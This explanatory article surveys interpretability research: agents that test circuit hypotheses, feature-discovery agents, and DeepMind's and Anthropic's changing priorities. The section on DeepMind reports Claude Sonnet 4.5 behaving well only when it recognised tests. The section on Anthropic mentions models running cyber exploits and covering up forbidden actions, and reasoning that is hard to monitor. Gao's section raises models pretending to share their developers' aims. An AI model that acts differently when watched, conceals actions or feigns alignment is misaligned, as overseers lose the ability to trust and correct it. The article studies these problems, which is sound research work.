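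Each retry gives an agent another chance to accept a wrong hypothesis. If a weak test passes wrong hypotheses 10% of the time, an agent that tries up to three of them has a 27% chance of accepting one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the salmon result to a similar error in the standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number. An analyst who uses an agent should therefore keep the rejected hypotheses and retest the accepted one on new inputs. Khan and colleagues likewise want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

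Validation helped when it worked. Without it, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. It fell only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4, whose tests often failed to run.

However, an agent can describe a task correctly without understanding the circuit, so an accurate description is weak evidence that it has found the algorithm. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without making it follow their procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE running on the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

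Models released since these tests are more capable and probably make fewer programming mistakes, but better code would not by itself fix a test that cannot distinguish between two explanations. Newer models have done well where something outside the agent checks the result. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs about extracted machines that Papazov and colleagues verified, and a wrong proof is easier to catch than a plausible but wrong description of an attention head.

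### Real circuits and remembered answers

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Some attention heads in the circuit move the numbers to the last token. Others look important when the logit lens converts their output into a prediction, but ablating them hardly changes the answer. The researchers wrote reference descriptions based on their own interventions, and three people rated the agents' descriptions against them.

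| Model running the agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small transformers but did worst on this language model circuit. It often assumed that a component had caused the answer because its output matched it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the reversal shows that a good benchmark score may not carry over to a language model. Claude recognised which late components were redundant, which is encouraging.

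Another problem with testing agents on real circuits is that the answers may be in their training data. An agent asked about the name circuit could repeat what Wang and colleagues published without running a useful experiment. According to Khan and colleagues, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparisons with published expert explanations are vulnerable to this kind of recall. Khan and colleagues therefore left out InterpBench's two versions of the name task. They chose the Llama circuit partly because it was published after the three models' reported training cutoffs. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, so researchers will keep needing new circuits.

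### Agents that find and describe features

Explaining a component is easier once someone has picked it out, but a sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features in one layer, and an analyst interested in Spanish text, for example, may not know which to inspect. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that both finds features and explains them.

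Its first agent runs the model on groups of prompts and looks for features that are more active on one group than on the others, correcting for the number of features tested. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them. The features kept for five language families, and for code, mathematics and harmful content, were much more active on matching prompts than on random ones.

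A second agent refines the description of a single feature. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it where it did badly. One feature's first description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but after revision the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. For another feature, descriptions about code and about medical research scored similarly, and the agent reported that the feature seemed to have more than one meaning.

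A refined description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures exaggerate the benefit of refinement, because each original was compared with up to four refined versions. If there were four and all five descriptions were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also revised its descriptions based on the same measures used to rank them. The French example is therefore better evidence for the method than the percentages, and comparing only the original and final descriptions on new prompts would be better still.

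### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

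Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had hoped would give an interpretable description of any activation. The team judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team couldn't tell from better scores whether it was getting closer to its goal. It learned far more from trying to use the features, for example by comparing them with ordinary probes for detecting harmful intent.

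The post's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, which did not require knowing how the model recognised tests. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so 8% is a rough figure, but the experiment revealed misbehaviour that the original tests had missed.

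The team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is more pessimistic about the strongest version of the goal, full understanding. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that it "hasn't really panned out" and that models are too messy for the robust guarantees some people want from interpretability. Nanda still expects partial understanding to keep producing useful tools.

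Critics of the change worry that it will harm basic research. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so choosing projects by their expected impact may steer researchers away from important discoveries. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the proxy tasks because methods that look inside a model take extra work yet have to beat methods that don't. The work that survives is then whatever scored well, which may not be what taught researchers most.

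This last objection is partly right. A probe can score higher in such a comparison even if we learn less from it about how the model processes a request. But the team's experience shows that a measure of understanding can also improve for months without anyone learning much. A good compromise is to choose proxy tasks that require understanding the mechanism, such as predicting an error nobody has yet observed. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse models passed a test of this kind.

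### Anthropic's shift

Anthropic's interpretability team had long worked towards fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, studying models at several levels of abstraction.

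One reason to continue this work is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, researchers need tools that read activations directly.

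The second reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what information drove a model's decision, and its outputs may not reveal that. Such an investigation covers one decision or a family of similar ones, so it can succeed without a map of the whole model.

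### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that understanding the mechanism matters most when behaviour cannot distinguish between rival explanations, as when a model might be pretending to share its developers' aims. He also cites progress in finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously. The leaky parity counter is a small example of the first argument. The second argument is currently weaker, because the weight-sparse models are small and Drori's tests cast doubt on the search for their circuits.

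ARC also wants more ambitious work, but on much smaller networks. It argues that researchers should first learn what a complete explanation looks like in networks small enough to check, because a partial explanation of a huge model doesn't show how much is missing. However, methods for tiny networks may not scale, and ARC's own results became less complete as its networks grew.

Cammarata's essay makes the most optimistic case. If a model's own neurons are readable, researchers can skip the second network and have agents run experiments on neurons in bulk. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes some reactions. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.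 Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's percentage and Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job are compatible because they measure different things. A label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Agents can produce labels quickly, so a growing share of the remaining work is describing how neurons combine and testing those descriptions. Khan and colleagues found agents least reliable at these two tasks.

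In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the whole approach, arguing that complex systems often cannot be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for a person to grasp. They recommend studying the higher-level patterns in a network's activations instead, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules.

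Their argument is strongest against trying to account for every weight in a large model. It is weaker against reverse engineering in general, because researchers have already found mechanisms at higher levels, such as the line that tracks a review's sentiment and the curve that tracks character counts. In both cases, researchers could still test the description by calculating or changing what the network would do next.

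### Feasibility and urgency

Some of these disagreements are about whether full understanding is possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott think complexity is the obstacle, and Nanda doubts that anyone will understand enough of a model's messy details to give strong guarantees. Gao and Cammarata are more hopeful, and ARC thinks small networks are the right place to find out. A good accuracy estimate for AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, or a description of a large model's neurons that correctly predicted its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, would support the more hopeful view. Repeated failure on networks with a few hundred parameters would be evidence against it.

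Anthropic shifted mainly for reasons of urgency. Models are already causing incidents, so someone can believe that full understanding is achievable in ten years and still work on monitoring now. Google DeepMind's team gives reasons based on both urgency and feasibility. But urgency alone doesn't settle the choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called working out how models think a task "of overriding importance", and a researcher who agrees might see that as a reason to fund the long-term programme as well as the short-term one. Barez and colleagues treat practical, ambitious and automated interpretability as separate research orientations with different trade-offs, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow.

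AI agents that could design and run sound tests would let researchers examine far more components, which would weaken the objection that the work takes too many people. They would not resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, because a correct explanation of a large model might still be too long for anyone to read. ARC plans to have algorithms use such explanations instead, but people would then need a way to check the explanations without reading them in full. Progress that makes agents better researchers also brings more capable models into use sooner, so automating the analysis does not guarantee that understanding will catch up.
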